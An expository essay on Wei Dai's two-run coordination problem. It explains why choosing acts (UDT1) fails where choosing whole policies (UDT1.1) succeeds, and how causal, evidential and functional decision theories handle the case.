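# The two-run coordination problem: two copies of one algorithm that must give different answers

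## The problem, its origin and the ideas needed to follow it

The two-run coordination problem (the two-run problem, for short) is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. One decision procedure runs twice, on different inputs. The two runs cannot communicate, and they earn money only if their outputs differ. Wei Dai, who wrote on decision theory at the online forum LessWrong, devised the puzzle in 2010 as a counterexample to a theory of his own. Under that theory, an agent chose an act for the input it had received, but the puzzle requires it to choose a rule covering both inputs.

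Dai told the problem as a story about a person. Omega, a very powerful fictional being common in the forum's thought experiments, tells you that there are now two copies of you, numbered 1 and 2, and that you are copy 1. You must pick A or B without conferring with the other copy. Each of you gets $10 if your picks differ and nothing if they match. Copy 2 hears the same speech, except that its number is 2. Omega usually predicts people's choices almost perfectly in these stories, but here it only describes the situation and pays.

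Tyrrell McAllister, another contributor to the forum, restated the problem without a person in it. In a comment under his 2010 post *UDT agents as deontologists*, he described a single world-program, a program that represents everything that happens. It runs the decision algorithm twice, once on input 1 and once on input 2. Each run outputs A or B, so the world-program has four possible execution histories, which McAllister labelled E, F, G and H.

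| History | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each run gets | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | A | A | $0 | 0 |
| F | A | B | $10 | 20 |
| G | B | A | $10 | 20 |
| H | B | B | $0 | 0 |

McAllister counted the money of both runs together, so a history that brings each run $10 is worth $20. Readers of Dai's story may wonder what copying would feel like, or which copy is the original. McAllister's program version avoids such distractions. It involves one algorithm, S, and two facts about it: its output on 1, written S(1), and its output on 2, written S(2).

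An *act* is the output on one input, such as A on input 1. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. With two inputs and two outputs there are four policies: AA, BB, AB and BA, with the output on input 1 written first. Each policy fixes exactly one history (AB, for instance, yields F), but an act is compatible with more than one. Output A on input 1 fits both E, which is worth nothing, and F, which is worth 20, so valuing that act requires a view about what the other run will do.

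### Why the copies have nothing to quarrel about

Both copies always get the same amount, so a copy ranks F and G above E and H whether it cares only about its own money or about the total. If the copies fail to collect the money, selfishness is not the reason, and making them more altruistic would not help.

The prisoner's dilemma between twins, a better-known puzzle about players who think alike, lacks this feature. Each twin either cooperates or defects. Suppose that each gets $10 if both cooperate and $5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other twin gets nothing. A selfish twin earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the other does. A twin who cares about the total does better by cooperating, which raises it from $15 to $20 if the other cooperates and from $10 to $15 if the other defects. So what a twin should do depends heavily on what the twin wants, even before we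 consider their resemblance.

The players' resemblance also has a different effect in the two problems. In the dilemma, the twins do better if both cooperate than if both defect, so once they are sure to match, they can choose the better of the two matching outcomes. In the two-run problem, both matching outcomes have a payoff of zero.

### What connects two runs that cannot talk

Dai's account of the connection predates the puzzle. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return an output string Y. To compare Y with an alternative Z, it works out what would follow if S returned Y instead of Z on input X.

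The most direct consequences are computational: any program that calls S on X receives Y. Dai called the less direct ones logical consequences. Suppose that a program never calls S but calls a different subroutine, S′, which always gives the same output as S for the same input. No signal passes from S to S′, but fixing the output of S also fixes the output of S′. Dai also mentioned partial matches, such as a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that agrees with S on some inputs and perhaps not on others. Writers on the subject call this relationship *logical correlation*. Two outputs depend on each other because the same computation, or a similar one, produces both, without any causal link between them.

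No real reasoner can trace all such consequences, because none knows every mathematical truth. Dai filled the gap with a "mathematical intuition", a part of the algorithm that assigns probabilities to the ways the world-program might run if the algorithm gave a certain output. He did not explain how it would arrive at them, and he called reasoning under logical uncertainty an open problem. McAllister's short formal note, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, does not explain this either, and its definitions leave open how much of the world-program's source code the intuition can inspect. The omission matters in the two-run problem because the value of outputting A on input 1 depends entirely on the probability that the mathematical intuition then gives to S(2) being B.

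Dai's 2009 post applies the theory to counterfactual mugging, a problem that logical correlation handles well and that Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March. Omega tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, Omega asks the AI for $100 on heads. On tails it pays the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have handed over the $100 on heads. If the AI starts with $100 and Omega predicts perfectly, an algorithm that pays on heads ends up with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. An algorithm that refuses ends up with $100 either way. An agent that sees heads and does an ordinary Bayesian update stops caring about the tails branch and keeps the $100. Dai's algorithm still weighs both branches as it would have before the toss, so it pays.

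The correlation in that example is very simple. The AI's answer and Omega's prediction both concern S's output on the same input, "heads", so a good prediction will match the answer. In the two-run problem, the two copies get different inputs, 1 and 2, and an algorithm's output on one need not be related to its output on the other.

### Four theories of choice

Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act with the best expected consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the relevant dependence of outcomes on acts as "causal rather than merely evidential". Since neither copy can influence the other, a causal theorist holds fixed whatever the other copy will do.

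In evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act that it would consider the best news to learn it had chosen. It computes each act's expected utility by Bayes' rule, counting the act itself as evidence. According to LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, this way of choosing permits cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas, if the players think their decisions are sufficiently correlated.

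Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory in 2017. Under this theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision function and works out what would follow if the function had that output. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, interprets the theory as based on the conviction that a pattern of behaviour should be judged rational by how good it is for the agent.

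Dai proposed updateless decision theory. An agent that follows it judges its options by its prior beliefs, without updating on the input it has received. The options are acts in the first version, UDT1, and policies in the repaired version, UDT1.1.

### Equilibrium and location

A game theorist would treat the two runs as players with identical payoffs and look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. F and G are both equilibria, because each run has $10 and a run that switched alone would leave both with nothing. E and H are not, because a run that switched alone would gain $10. If both runs switched at once, they would match again and still have nothing. The definition provides no basis for choosing between F and G.

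The story about copies also involves *self-locating belief*, which is belief about which person, copy or moment one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He can learn a great deal about both and still not know that *he* is Lingens or that *this* is the library described.

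Unlike Lingens, a copy in Dai's problem that reads the number 1 knows exactly which copy it is. But reading "1" rules out none of the four histories, since both inputs occur in all of them, so the copy learns nothing about the world. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, an agent who sees heads learns how the coin fell. The difficulty in the two-run problem therefore doesn't come from ignorance of one's place, and it doesn't obviously come from ordinary updating either.

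### How the problem came about, and what Dai wanted from it

The *Timeline of decision theory*, which Issa Rice began, dates Dai's first post to 13 August 2009. Dai said he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish his timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. He therefore tried to combine ideas from the forum's discussions with a few of his own into something less prone to paradox, which was later named "updateless".

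Dai introduced the two-run problem on 18 February 2010 in the post "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)". He explained that, when discussing examples, he had often described his algorithm as finding the best overall strategy and then following it, but the definition he had written down only had it find the best output for the input it received. He had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would also produce the best overall strategy, because the algorithm took account of logical correlations between its own runs. The two-run problem appeared to be a counterexample to that assumption, and he proposed UDT1.1 as a fix.

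The wider description caught on. Three months later, the forum member AlephNeil (2010) explained the theory to newcomers in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, and in the comments summarized it as an instruction to choose the strategy with the greatest expected utility. McAllister defines the two versions separately in a formal note whose references carry the date 23 July 2011.

Some of Dai's first readers responded to the 2010 post by solving the puzzle. One of them, Mitchell Porter, explained in detail how he would do it. Dai replied that this missed the point. The sample problem was not hard in itself, he wrote; people can obviously find some way to make the right decision, and his own post had given a method. He was asking whether an algorithm could get there "through consideration of logical correlation alone". He also complained more generally that people presented with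 a decision problem start to talk about how *they* would decide, when the task is to design an algorithm that solves that problem and every other problem it might face.

One reader objected that he did not know what a correlation between different instances of oneself was supposed to be, or why anyone should want to rely on it. He wrote that surely one just wants to make the right decisions. That seems reasonable for a person who meets Omega once, since any trick that gets the $10 will do. But the designer of an algorithm writes S once, before she knows which problems it will face, and she cannot step in later to tell run 2 to do the opposite of run 1. If the two outputs are to differ, the difference has to come from the general rule by which S chooses, or from something she has added to that rule.

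## Choosing an act and choosing a policy: Dai's original case

UDT1, the version that Dai published in 2009, does have a general rule for choosing, and McAllister states it as a formula. On receiving input X, the algorithm gives each possible output Y the score

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, h) × U(h), summed over every possible history h,

and returns the output with the highest score. U(h) is the utility of a history. M is the mathematical intuition, and M(X, Y, h) is the probability it gives to history h on the supposition that the algorithm returns Y on input X. (McAllister writes E for h, which would clash here with the history named E.)

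Take the run that receives input 1, and suppose that it considers A. In histories G and H this run outputs B, so both get probability zero. That leaves E and F:

EU_1(A) = M(1, A, E) × 0 + M(1, A, F) × 20

The score of A is therefore 20 times the probability that the other run outputs B if this one outputs A. Likewise, the score of B is 20 times the probability that the other run outputs A if this one outputs B. The run has no other information to use.

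### Why A and B tie

Dai tried the two simplest beliefs about how the outputs are related. Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B then implies S(2) = B, so both acts lead to a match and are worth nothing. Now suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B then implies S(2) = A, so both acts are worth 20. The agent is indifferent, so, as Dai put it, it might as well choose A. But the run on input 2 goes through the same reasoning and also outputs A, so nobody gets any money.

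Many beliefs lie between these two, with a correlation that is real but imperfect. Neither Dai's post nor McAllister's note works them out, but the formula makes it easy. Let p be the probability that the other run matches, whichever act this one chooses. Then

EU_1(A) = p × U(E) + (1 − p) × U(F) = 20(1 − p)

EU_1(B) = p × U(H) + (1 − p) × U(G) = 20(1 − p)

The run on input 2 gets the same two scores. If a run assigns a 90% probability to a match, both acts are worth 2. At 50% both are worth 10, and at 10% both are worth 18. The probability changes the expected payoff but never makes one act better than the other, so making the correlation stronger or weaker cannot help.

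Correlation usually matters more than it does in the two-run problem. In the twins' prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, a selfish twin who expects a match with probability p gets an expected 10p from cooperating and 5p + 15(1 − p), or 15 − 10p, from defecting. Cooperating is better when p exceeds 3/4, so a twin who becomes more confident of the resemblance may change her choice, whereas the two-run problem has no such threshold.

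The tie depends on a match being equally likely after A and after B. If the two probabilities differ, the agent prefers whichever act is less likely to bring a match. Dai's argument needs a symmetry between the outputs, and the payoffs have one, since swapping A and B throughout leaves every payment unchanged. One of Dai's readers objected to the appeal to symmetry because being given 1 and being given 2 are not really symmetrical. That is true, but it doesn't break the tie. The run on input 1 could put the chance of a match at 30% and the run on input 2 could put it at 80%, and each run's two acts would still have equal expected value, 14 for the first run and 4 for the second.

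The same reader added that "1A 2B" makes more sense than the reverse. This preference treats the letters differently, and McAllister later constructed lopsided beliefs with which UDT1 succeeds. But such beliefs must come from something other than the payoffs.

### The tie-breaking rule settles the result

When the scores are equal, the formula does not determine which option to choose. *Towards a New Decision Theory* has the algorithm output a string that maximizes expected utility, and McAllister writes of *the* output that does so. Neither text gives a rule for ties, though any actual program must break them somehow. Dai in effect supplied a rule when he wrote that the agent might as well choose A. He did not compare it with others, but the comparison follows directly from his payoffs.

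| Tie-breaking rule under UDT1 | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Chance that they differ | Average for each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in the alphabet | A | A | 0 | $0 |
| Last in the alphabet | B | B | 0 | $0 |
| A separate fair coin for each run | A or B | A or B | 1/2 | $5 |
| A on odd inputs, B on even inputs | A | B | 1 | $10 |

Both alphabetical rules fail because they ignore the input. The two runs share a program and face the same tie, so a rule that ignores the input must give them the same act. The coins do better only because they land differently in two of the four equally likely results. The odd-and-even rule earns the full amount because it uses the number, which is the only thing that distinguishes the runs.

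The table omits the probability p because it doesn't affect the payoff. An agent that is certain the outputs will differ and breaks ties alphabetically values both acts at 20 but gets nothing. If it is certain the outputs will match but breaks ties by the odd-and-even rule, it values both acts at 0, and each run gets $10.

A deterministic tie-breaking rule fixes one output for input 1 and one for input 2, as a policy does. A programmer who adds such a rule to UDT1 has therefore chosen a policy for the two-run problem without using UDT1's expected-utility calculation.

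### Comparing whole policies

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, brings that choice into the calculation. The algorithm puts its input aside and scores policies. In McAllister's notation the mathematical intuition now takes a policy f in place of an input and an output, and the score becomes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, h) × U(h), again summed over every history h.

The algorithm first finds the policy f* with the highest score, then looks up what f* prescribes for the input it received. McAllister points out that if the algorithm remembers f*, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

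In the two-run problem, policies AA and BB produce histories E and H, and each scores 0. AB and BA produce F and G, and each scores 20. A policy fixes what both runs do, so every probability is zero or one. The algorithm doesn't need to estimate what the other run will do, and p no longer appears in the calculation. In Dai's example, UDT1.1 is indifferent between AB and BA and picks AB, so it returns A on input 1. The other copy goes through the same steps, also picks AB, and returns B on input 2. Each copy gets $10.

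Dai's 2009 post already contains a small search over policies. In one example, an AI watches balls being drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and before each draw it states the probability that the ball will be red. Dai suggested that the AI could approximate the best predictions by generating random functions that map past draws to predictions, computing each function's average score, and repeating this many times.

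But in that example it makes no difference whether the AI optimizes one prediction at a time or the whole function. The total score is a sum in which each term depends on a single prediction, so choosing the best prediction for every sequence of draws also gives the best function. Counterfactual mugging, the post's other example, involves the algorithm's output on only one input, "heads". Neither example could have revealed the gap between Dai's informal description of his algorithm and its written definition, but the two-run problem does because the payment depends on two outputs jointly.

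In a later exchange on the forum, a reader objected to putting the input aside. He argued that an agent that has seen the 1 can no longer choose a whole function, only the function's value at 1. McAllister answered that the agent has received the input but has not looked at it. It could store the input unread in an external memory, choose a policy, and then read the input. He did not think this required any binding commitment, because an agent programmed to work in this order will do so.

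The reader replied with a case in which the number matters more. Copy 1 dies if the letters match, and copy 2 dies if they differ. He would choose at random there, so that his other copy could not take advantage of him. McAllister thought that an agent who expects its preferences to change has even more reason to decide before the change. But for an agent that values the two copies equally, deciding early does not help it choose in this case, because each of the four policies leaves exactly one survivor. Dai's problem is easier because both copies want the outputs to differ, and learning their numbers does not change that.

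### Both runs must select the same policy

UDT1.1 also has a tie, between the policies AB and BA. Dai's example works because the other copy "also picks" AB. Both runs must select the same one of these two best policies, as the four possible combinations show.

| Run 1 selects | Run 2 selects | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each run gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | AB | A | B | $10 |
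| AB | BA | A | A | $0 |
| BA | AB | B | B | $0 |
| BA | BA | B | A | $10 |

Suppose each run flips its own fair coin to choose between the two best policies. The four rows are then equally likely, so the runs fail half the time and each earns $5 on average. A UDT1 agent that flips coins between A and B does just as well. Dai's post does not consider choosing a policy by coin flip, and McAllister's formal definition does not exclude it. The definition requires the algorithm to choose its policy without using the input, and a coin flip meets that requirement.

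The coin-flipping run misapplies the score. EU(AB) is the utility that results if *the algorithm* implements AB, outputting A on input 1 and B on input 2. When the runs flip separate coins, the algorithm implements no fixed policy. A run whose coin selects AB settles its own output but does not make the other run follow AB, so the figure of 20 does not apply.

Any fixed rule that ignores the input avoids this. Alphabetical order selects AB in both runs, and reverse alphabetical order selects BA in both, which is just as good. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a post about players who assume that others like them will choose alike, makes the same point about players who can see their numbers. It suggests that player 1 take option 1 and player 2 take option 2, "or whatever", since the players "just have to agree on an anti-matching policy". Two runs of one deterministic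 program agree on a policy because they go through the same list in the same order and stop at the same place. McAllister, in a 2010 comment, treated a dictionary-order tie-breaker as part of UDT1.1, although his formal note does not contain one.

"Ignoring the input" has to mean ignoring everything that differs between the runs, not only the number. For example, Omega might offer "A or B" to copy 1 but "B or A" to copy 2. If each run lists the policies in the order in which it heard the options and picks the first of those tied for best, copy 1 selects AB and copy 2 selects BA, so both output A. A program avoids this problem if it ignores everything it heard, including the wording.

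UDT1.1 changes which tie-breaking rules work. "Take the first of the best options" earns nothing under UDT1 but $10 for each run under UDT1.1. "Take the first on odd inputs and the second on even inputs" succeeds under UDT1, where the runs output A and B. It fails under UDT1.1, because run 1 selects AB and run 2 selects BA, so both output A.

A rule that ignores the input makes both runs choose the same item from the list. If the items are acts, the runs give the same output and fail. If the items are the policies AB and BA, the runs succeed, because either policy assigns different outputs to the two inputs. The copies' similarity is therefore a disadvantage under UDT1 unless something else makes their outputs differ. UDT1.1 only requires them to choose the same policy, as two runs of a deterministic program would anyway.

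The claim on LessWrong's reference page that choosing a whole policy eliminates self-coordination problems is therefore slightly too strong. It holds for agents with a fixed tie-breaking rule and for cases with a single best policy, such as the page's own example. But if each copy breaks ties by flipping its own coin, UDT1.1 fails in Dai's problem as often as UDT1 does.

### Is a sensible way of breaking ties enough?

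Some readers of Dai's post thought that none of this machinery was necessary. Mitchell Porter said that the correspondence A = 1, B = 2 had come to his mind unprompted, from the numbering of the alphabet from 1 to 26, so there was a good chance that it would also occur to his copy. As number 1, he would choose A and hope that his copy had chosen B by the same reasoning.

Another reader generalized from this, arguing that ordinary expected utility maximization solves the problem if the agent tends to break ties as Porter does. An agent that lacks this tendency but expects to meet such problems would aspire to develop it. Someone objected that this sounded like a decision theory of "Decide to use the best decision theory." The reply was that it wasn't really one, because an agent that decides deterministically should be all right in this example, and only agents inclined to randomize might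 have trouble.

A tie-breaking rule needs to be more than deterministic. Choosing the first letter in the alphabet is deterministic, but it earns nothing under UDT1. Two of the four deterministic ways to break the tie fail. Porter's succeeds because it makes the letter depend on the number, so in this problem it is the same as the odd-and-even rule. With that dependence added as a requirement, the objection is correct as far as it goes. An agent that scores single acts and breaks ties as Porter does earns $10 per run, and UDT1.1 cannot earn more.

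Dai replied that the algorithm must handle other problems too. He did not give an example, but Vladimir Nesov raised a suitable variation in the same discussion. Suppose that Omega's rule is "You should give the same answer", and that each run gets $10 if the outputs match. For an agent that chooses acts and holds the same symmetric belief, A and B are now both worth 20p, so the tie-breaking rule again settles the result. Under Porter's rule, the runs output A and B and earn nothing, while under "first in the alphabet" both output A and earn $10 each.

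So no deterministic tie-breaker for acts can succeed in both problems if it depends only on the input and the tied outputs. It gives the same pair of answers in both, and a pair that wins in one problem loses in the other. UDT1.1 succeeds in both if it breaks ties alphabetically. When the outputs must match, the policies AA and BB tie for best at 20 each, and both runs select AA. When the outputs must differ, both runs select AB.

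The objector could still propose a tie-breaker that also takes account of Omega's rule, using Porter's correspondence when the answers must differ and the alphabet when they must match. That would work for these two problems, but either the designer or the tie-breaker must determine which pairing suits which rule. If the designer writes it in by hand, she must know beforehand which problems the algorithm will meet, and Dai's reply rules that out. If the tie-breaker determines it, it must calculate what each pair of outputs would earn and favour a pair that earns the most. With two inputs, that means comparing AA, BB, AB and BA, which is the calculation UDT1.1 performs.

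## The same case under causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Dai aimed his example at his own theory, but the two runs could follow any other theory of choice. A causal theorist treats the other run's output as fixed but unknown. Let q be her credence that it is B. If we count only her own $10, rather than the $20 that the two runs collect together, A is worth $10q and B is worth $10(1 − q). She should output A if q is above 1/2 and B if it is below.

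A causal theorist needs a credence about the other copy's choice in the two-run problem, but not in the twins' prisoner's dilemma. As Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, causal reasoning favours defecting in that dilemma whatever probability an agent gives to her twin's cooperation.

To collect the money, run 1 must also expect run 2 to output B, and run 2 must expect run 1 to output A. If instead each run is 70% confident that the other will output B, both value A at $7 and B at $3, so both output A and earn nothing.

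Game theory narrows the possibilities to three Nash equilibria but doesn't select one. They are AB, BA and a third in which each run flips a fair coin. A run will randomise in equilibrium only if A and B have the same expected payoff, which requires the other run to output B with probability 1/2. The other run is then randomising too, so by the same argument the first must also output B with probability 1/2. In this third equilibrium each run averages $5, as with separate coins under UDT1.

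### When a leaning counts as evidence

Because the runs share an algorithm, a run might treat its own leaning as evidence of the other's. Let x be the probability it assigns to outputting A, and suppose it assigns the same probability to the other run outputting A. Then q is 1 − x, so A is worth 10(1 − x) and B is worth 10x. At x = 0.8, A is worth $2 and B is worth $8, so the run's leaning towards A gives it a reason to choose B. At x = 0.2, the values swap and it has a reason to choose A. The reasoning is stable only at x = 1/2, where both acts are worth $5.

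Philosophers know this instability from a problem called Death in Damascus. A man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow and has already perfectly predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) values survival at $1,000,000 and charges the man $1,000 for fleeing to Aleppo. If he expects to stay in Damascus, Death is probably there and he should flee, but if he expects to flee, he should stay. They report that a procedure by the philosopher James Joyce settles at a 50.05% probability of staying, where the higher chance of meeting Death in Damascus offsets the $1,000 saved. The two-run problem has no travel costs, so it settles at exactly one half.

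In Death in Damascus, the man dies wherever he goes, but two undecided runs can still win. If each run flips its own fair coin, they average $5. If both use the same pseudorandom procedure with the same starting value, their answers always match and they get nothing. A causal theorist values her acts at $5 in either case, because she treats the other run's output as independent of hers. Yudkowsky and Soares object to the same kind of reasoning in Death in Damascus, where a causal agent refuses to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give him a 50% chance of survival. In the two-run problem, a causal agent relying on the shared pseudorandom procedure would also refuse to pay $1 for such a coin, although it would raise the agent's average from nothing to $5.

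A run might instead treat its leaning as evidence that the other run leans the opposite way. Then q equals x, A is worth 10x, and any leaning towards A grows stronger. This removes the instability, but the belief may be false. If both runs start with a slight leaning towards A, both end up certain of A and earn nothing.

### Making a plan before the copying

Suppose Omega explains the game before making the copies. There is still only one person, and her decision will influence both copies, so even a causal theorist can evaluate a whole plan. She adopts "1 takes A, 2 takes B", which is worth $10 to each copy. Afterwards, copy 1 remembers the plan and expects copy 2 to remember it too. Her q is close to 1, so A is worth almost $10 and B almost nothing. Even if she thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other copy will follow the plan, A is worth $6 and B $4, so she has no reason to depart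 from it.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist's plan conflicts with her later choice. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind, and otherwise it is empty. Before the prediction, a causal theorist would bind herself to take only the opaque box, because the expected payoff is $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. After the prediction, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so a causal theorist who had only planned to leave the $1,000 will take it. She needs something that binds her to her plan, whereas the two copies only need to remember theirs.

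Soares and Fallenstein show the same conflict with two programmers. In the prisoner's dilemma, a programmer who can alter one agent after the copying should, by causal reasoning, make it defect, but a programmer who writes the code that both agents will run should make it cooperate. In the two-run problem the programmers agree, because if the one who writes the shared code chooses AB, the one who can alter only copy 1 should leave it unchanged.

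Wolfgang Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* calls a plan "choosable" if it would be a rational choice for someone who could choose among whole plans, and "implementable" if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each point of choice. Schwarz is describing one agent acting at successive times, but the terms also fit two copies. AB is both choosable and implementable. Flipping two separate coins is implementable, because a copy that expects the other to flip a fair coin loses nothing by flipping one too. But it is not choosable, because nobody who could choose for both copies would accept $5 each instead of $10.

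Schwarz would probably not count this against causal theory. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, he argues that an agent controls only her present act and should treat her future acts as if they were someone else's. Separate agents can each choose rationally and still miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them. He also favours a version of causal theory that would exclude the coin flips in some cases. In this version, an agent may choose only among acts that would still look best once she had chosen them, and must take the best of these. If choosing A is a sign that the other run will output B, and choosing B is a sign that it will output A, then both letters qualify, each is worth $10, and the coin is worse. The rule still doesn't determine which letter to choose. If choosing A is a sign that the other run will also output A, neither letter qualifies.

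### A copy that made no plan

In Dai's story the copies already exist when Omega speaks, so nobody had a chance to plan. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that copy 1 may still act on the plan she would have made, since they hold that functional agents always act as they would have precommitted to act. For a causal theorist, that plan matters only as evidence of what copy 2 will do. On this view, copy 1 should follow the plan if she can work out which one she would have chosen and thinks it more likely than not that copy 2 will work out the same one.

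AB and BA would have been equally good commitments, so the agent may not know which one she would have made. If she always lists options alphabetically and takes the first of the best, she can infer that she would have chosen AB. But if she would have tossed a coin, she cannot tell which she would have chosen, because nobody tossed it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows which commitment she would have made, but a causal theorist sees no reason to honour it once the boxes are in place.

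### Evidence about the other copy

An evidential theorist compares the probability of a match given that she outputs A with the probability of a match given that she outputs B. As under UDT1, she prefers the output less likely to be matched and is indifferent if the probabilities are equal. For her, though, these are ordinary conditional probabilities, so data about other copies could make them differ.

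Suppose Omega shows both copies a record of 100 earlier pairs, of which 40 produced AB, 20 BA, 20 AA and 20 BB. Copy 1 took A in 60 of these pairs and earned $10 in 40 of them, so the new copy 1 values A at about $6.67. Copy 1 took B in the other 40 pairs and earned $10 in 20 of them, so the new copy 1 values B at $5 and outputs A. Copy 2 earned $10 in 40 of the 60 pairs where it took B and in 20 of the 40 where it took A, so the new copy 2 outputs B. Each new copy gets $10, although neither considered a policy.

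It is less clear that they should trust the record. If the earlier copies decided by other methods, their choices are poor evidence about how this algorithm decides. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential theorist refrains from smoking because smokers tend to have the lesion. But in a population of evidential theorists nobody would smoke, so that correlation would not exist. In the two-run problem, trusting the record confirms it, because if every new pair follows the record, every new pair produces AB. If the figures for AB and BA were swapped, every new pair would produce BA and confirm the record just as well.

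Something similar happens without a record if a run is almost sure what both runs will do and allows only for rare, independent accidents. If it expects AB, an accidental B on input 1 would match the other run's B and earn nothing, so A remains better. If it expects AA, an accidental B would earn $10, so the run would do better to choose B, contrary to what it expected. Expecting BA is as stable as expecting AB, and evidential theory gives no reason to start with one rather than the other.

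A self-confirming belief can also be a bad one to act on. In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take $1 or $100. She believes she will take the $100 only if a cosmic ray has struck her, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a medical check. If she follows evidential decision theory, she takes the $1, which makes her belief true.

### Setting the function's output on input 1

To work out what would follow if a decision function had a certain output, Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph that has nodes both for physical events and for the outputs of functions. To evaluate an act, the agent sets an output node to that act, follows the arrows to see what changes, and leaves everything else alone. On observation x, she chooses the act a that maximises

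E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where V is utility, P is her probability distribution and G is the graph. The observation is part of the node's name. A causal theorist who sees the number 1 updates her beliefs on having seen it, whereas a functional theorist who sees it sets the node for the output on input 1.

The effect on run 2 depends on the graph. If one node stands for the output on every input, setting it to either A or B makes both runs give that answer, and they get nothing. The theory handles twins in the prisoner's dilemma this way, but there both twins face the same question and matching answers are desirable.

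If each input has its own node and nothing links them, setting the first node to A leaves the second as uncertain as before, so A is worth 10q, as it is to a causal theorist. If the graph instead links the nodes so that they always agree or always differ, the two acts tie, as Dai found for UDT1. Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier theory, leaves the same question open, since it too has the agent choose as if she were setting the output of the computation she runs.

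Yudkowsky and Soares treat outputs on different inputs in two ways. One of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the agent sees whether the large box is full. Her output on seeing it full and her output on seeing it empty have separate nodes. When they evaluate the first output, they hold fixed the probability q that she would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty. Leaving the $1,000 behind is then worth 990,000 + 10q, and taking it is worth 10,010 + 990q. Since q adds at most $990, it doesn't affect the choice here, whereas the corresponding probability in the two-run problem determines the choice.

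Their other example is an agent who wants to get fit but dislikes going to the gym. If there are no relevant differences between this week's decision and next week's, they argue, she should assume that she will go next week if she goes today. Here the output on one input changes with the output on another. Applying this to the two runs requires judging whether the numbers 1 and 2 are a relevant difference. If they are not, the outputs match and the runs fail, but if they are, the agent still needs to know how her output depends on them.

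In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks whether we may keep a function's actual output for one problem fixed when we imagine a different output for another. If we may not, he warns, an agent will sometimes choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Dai's case raises the same question for two inputs. Keeping S(2) fixed leads back to 10q, and letting it vary requires a rule for how it varies.

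He also objects that the supposition is mathematically impossible. S(1) has only one value. If that value is A, then "S(1) is B" contradicts a mathematical truth, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including both "S(2) is A" and "S(2) is B". In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett uses this to argue against the theory, since an agent could "prove" that the act it ought to reject has an arbitrarily high utility.

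Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and a functional agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's prediction would change if her output did. That reply works better for predictors than for Dai's copies, because an accurate prediction has to change with the act it predicts, while one function's outputs on two different inputs need not change together. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, discusses one approach based on graphs and another based on proof search. Proof search would not obviously help here, since a proof that A on input 1 earns $10 would also have to establish the output on input 2.

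### Does functional decision theory choose acts or policies?

These problems arise because the agent evaluates one output at a time, which Dai's repair was meant to prevent. One forum contributor complained that functional decision theory lacks the repair and is a return to UDT1. The formula above supports his complaint, because it compares acts for a single observation. The 2017 paper also cites Dai's 2009 post but not the 2010 post that introduced the repair.

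Two of the paper's footnotes count against the complaint. In the first, Yudkowsky and Soares state that agents in their preferred version compare policies rather than acts. In the second, they explain that the agent sets a node for the whole function and then applies the chosen policy to her input. They left this version out to keep the exposition simple, because as far as they could tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents, and it changes nothing in the examples they discuss. The difference does matter in the two-run problem, where setting the whole function to AB or BA earns $10 for each run, as under UDT1.1.

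The contributor was therefore right about the published formula but wrong about the theory its authors preferred. This difference between the formula and the theory also affects their claim that functional agents act as they would have precommitted to act. Anyone who could precommit both runs would choose AB or BA, but an agent using the formula with unlinked nodes may be indifferent between A and B.

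Later descriptions do not settle whether functional decision theory selects an act or a policy. Levinstein and Soares (2020) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that functional agents consider which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcome, but "output" could mean an act or a policy. They also present the theory as a generalization of Dai's 2009 theory, which was UDT1.

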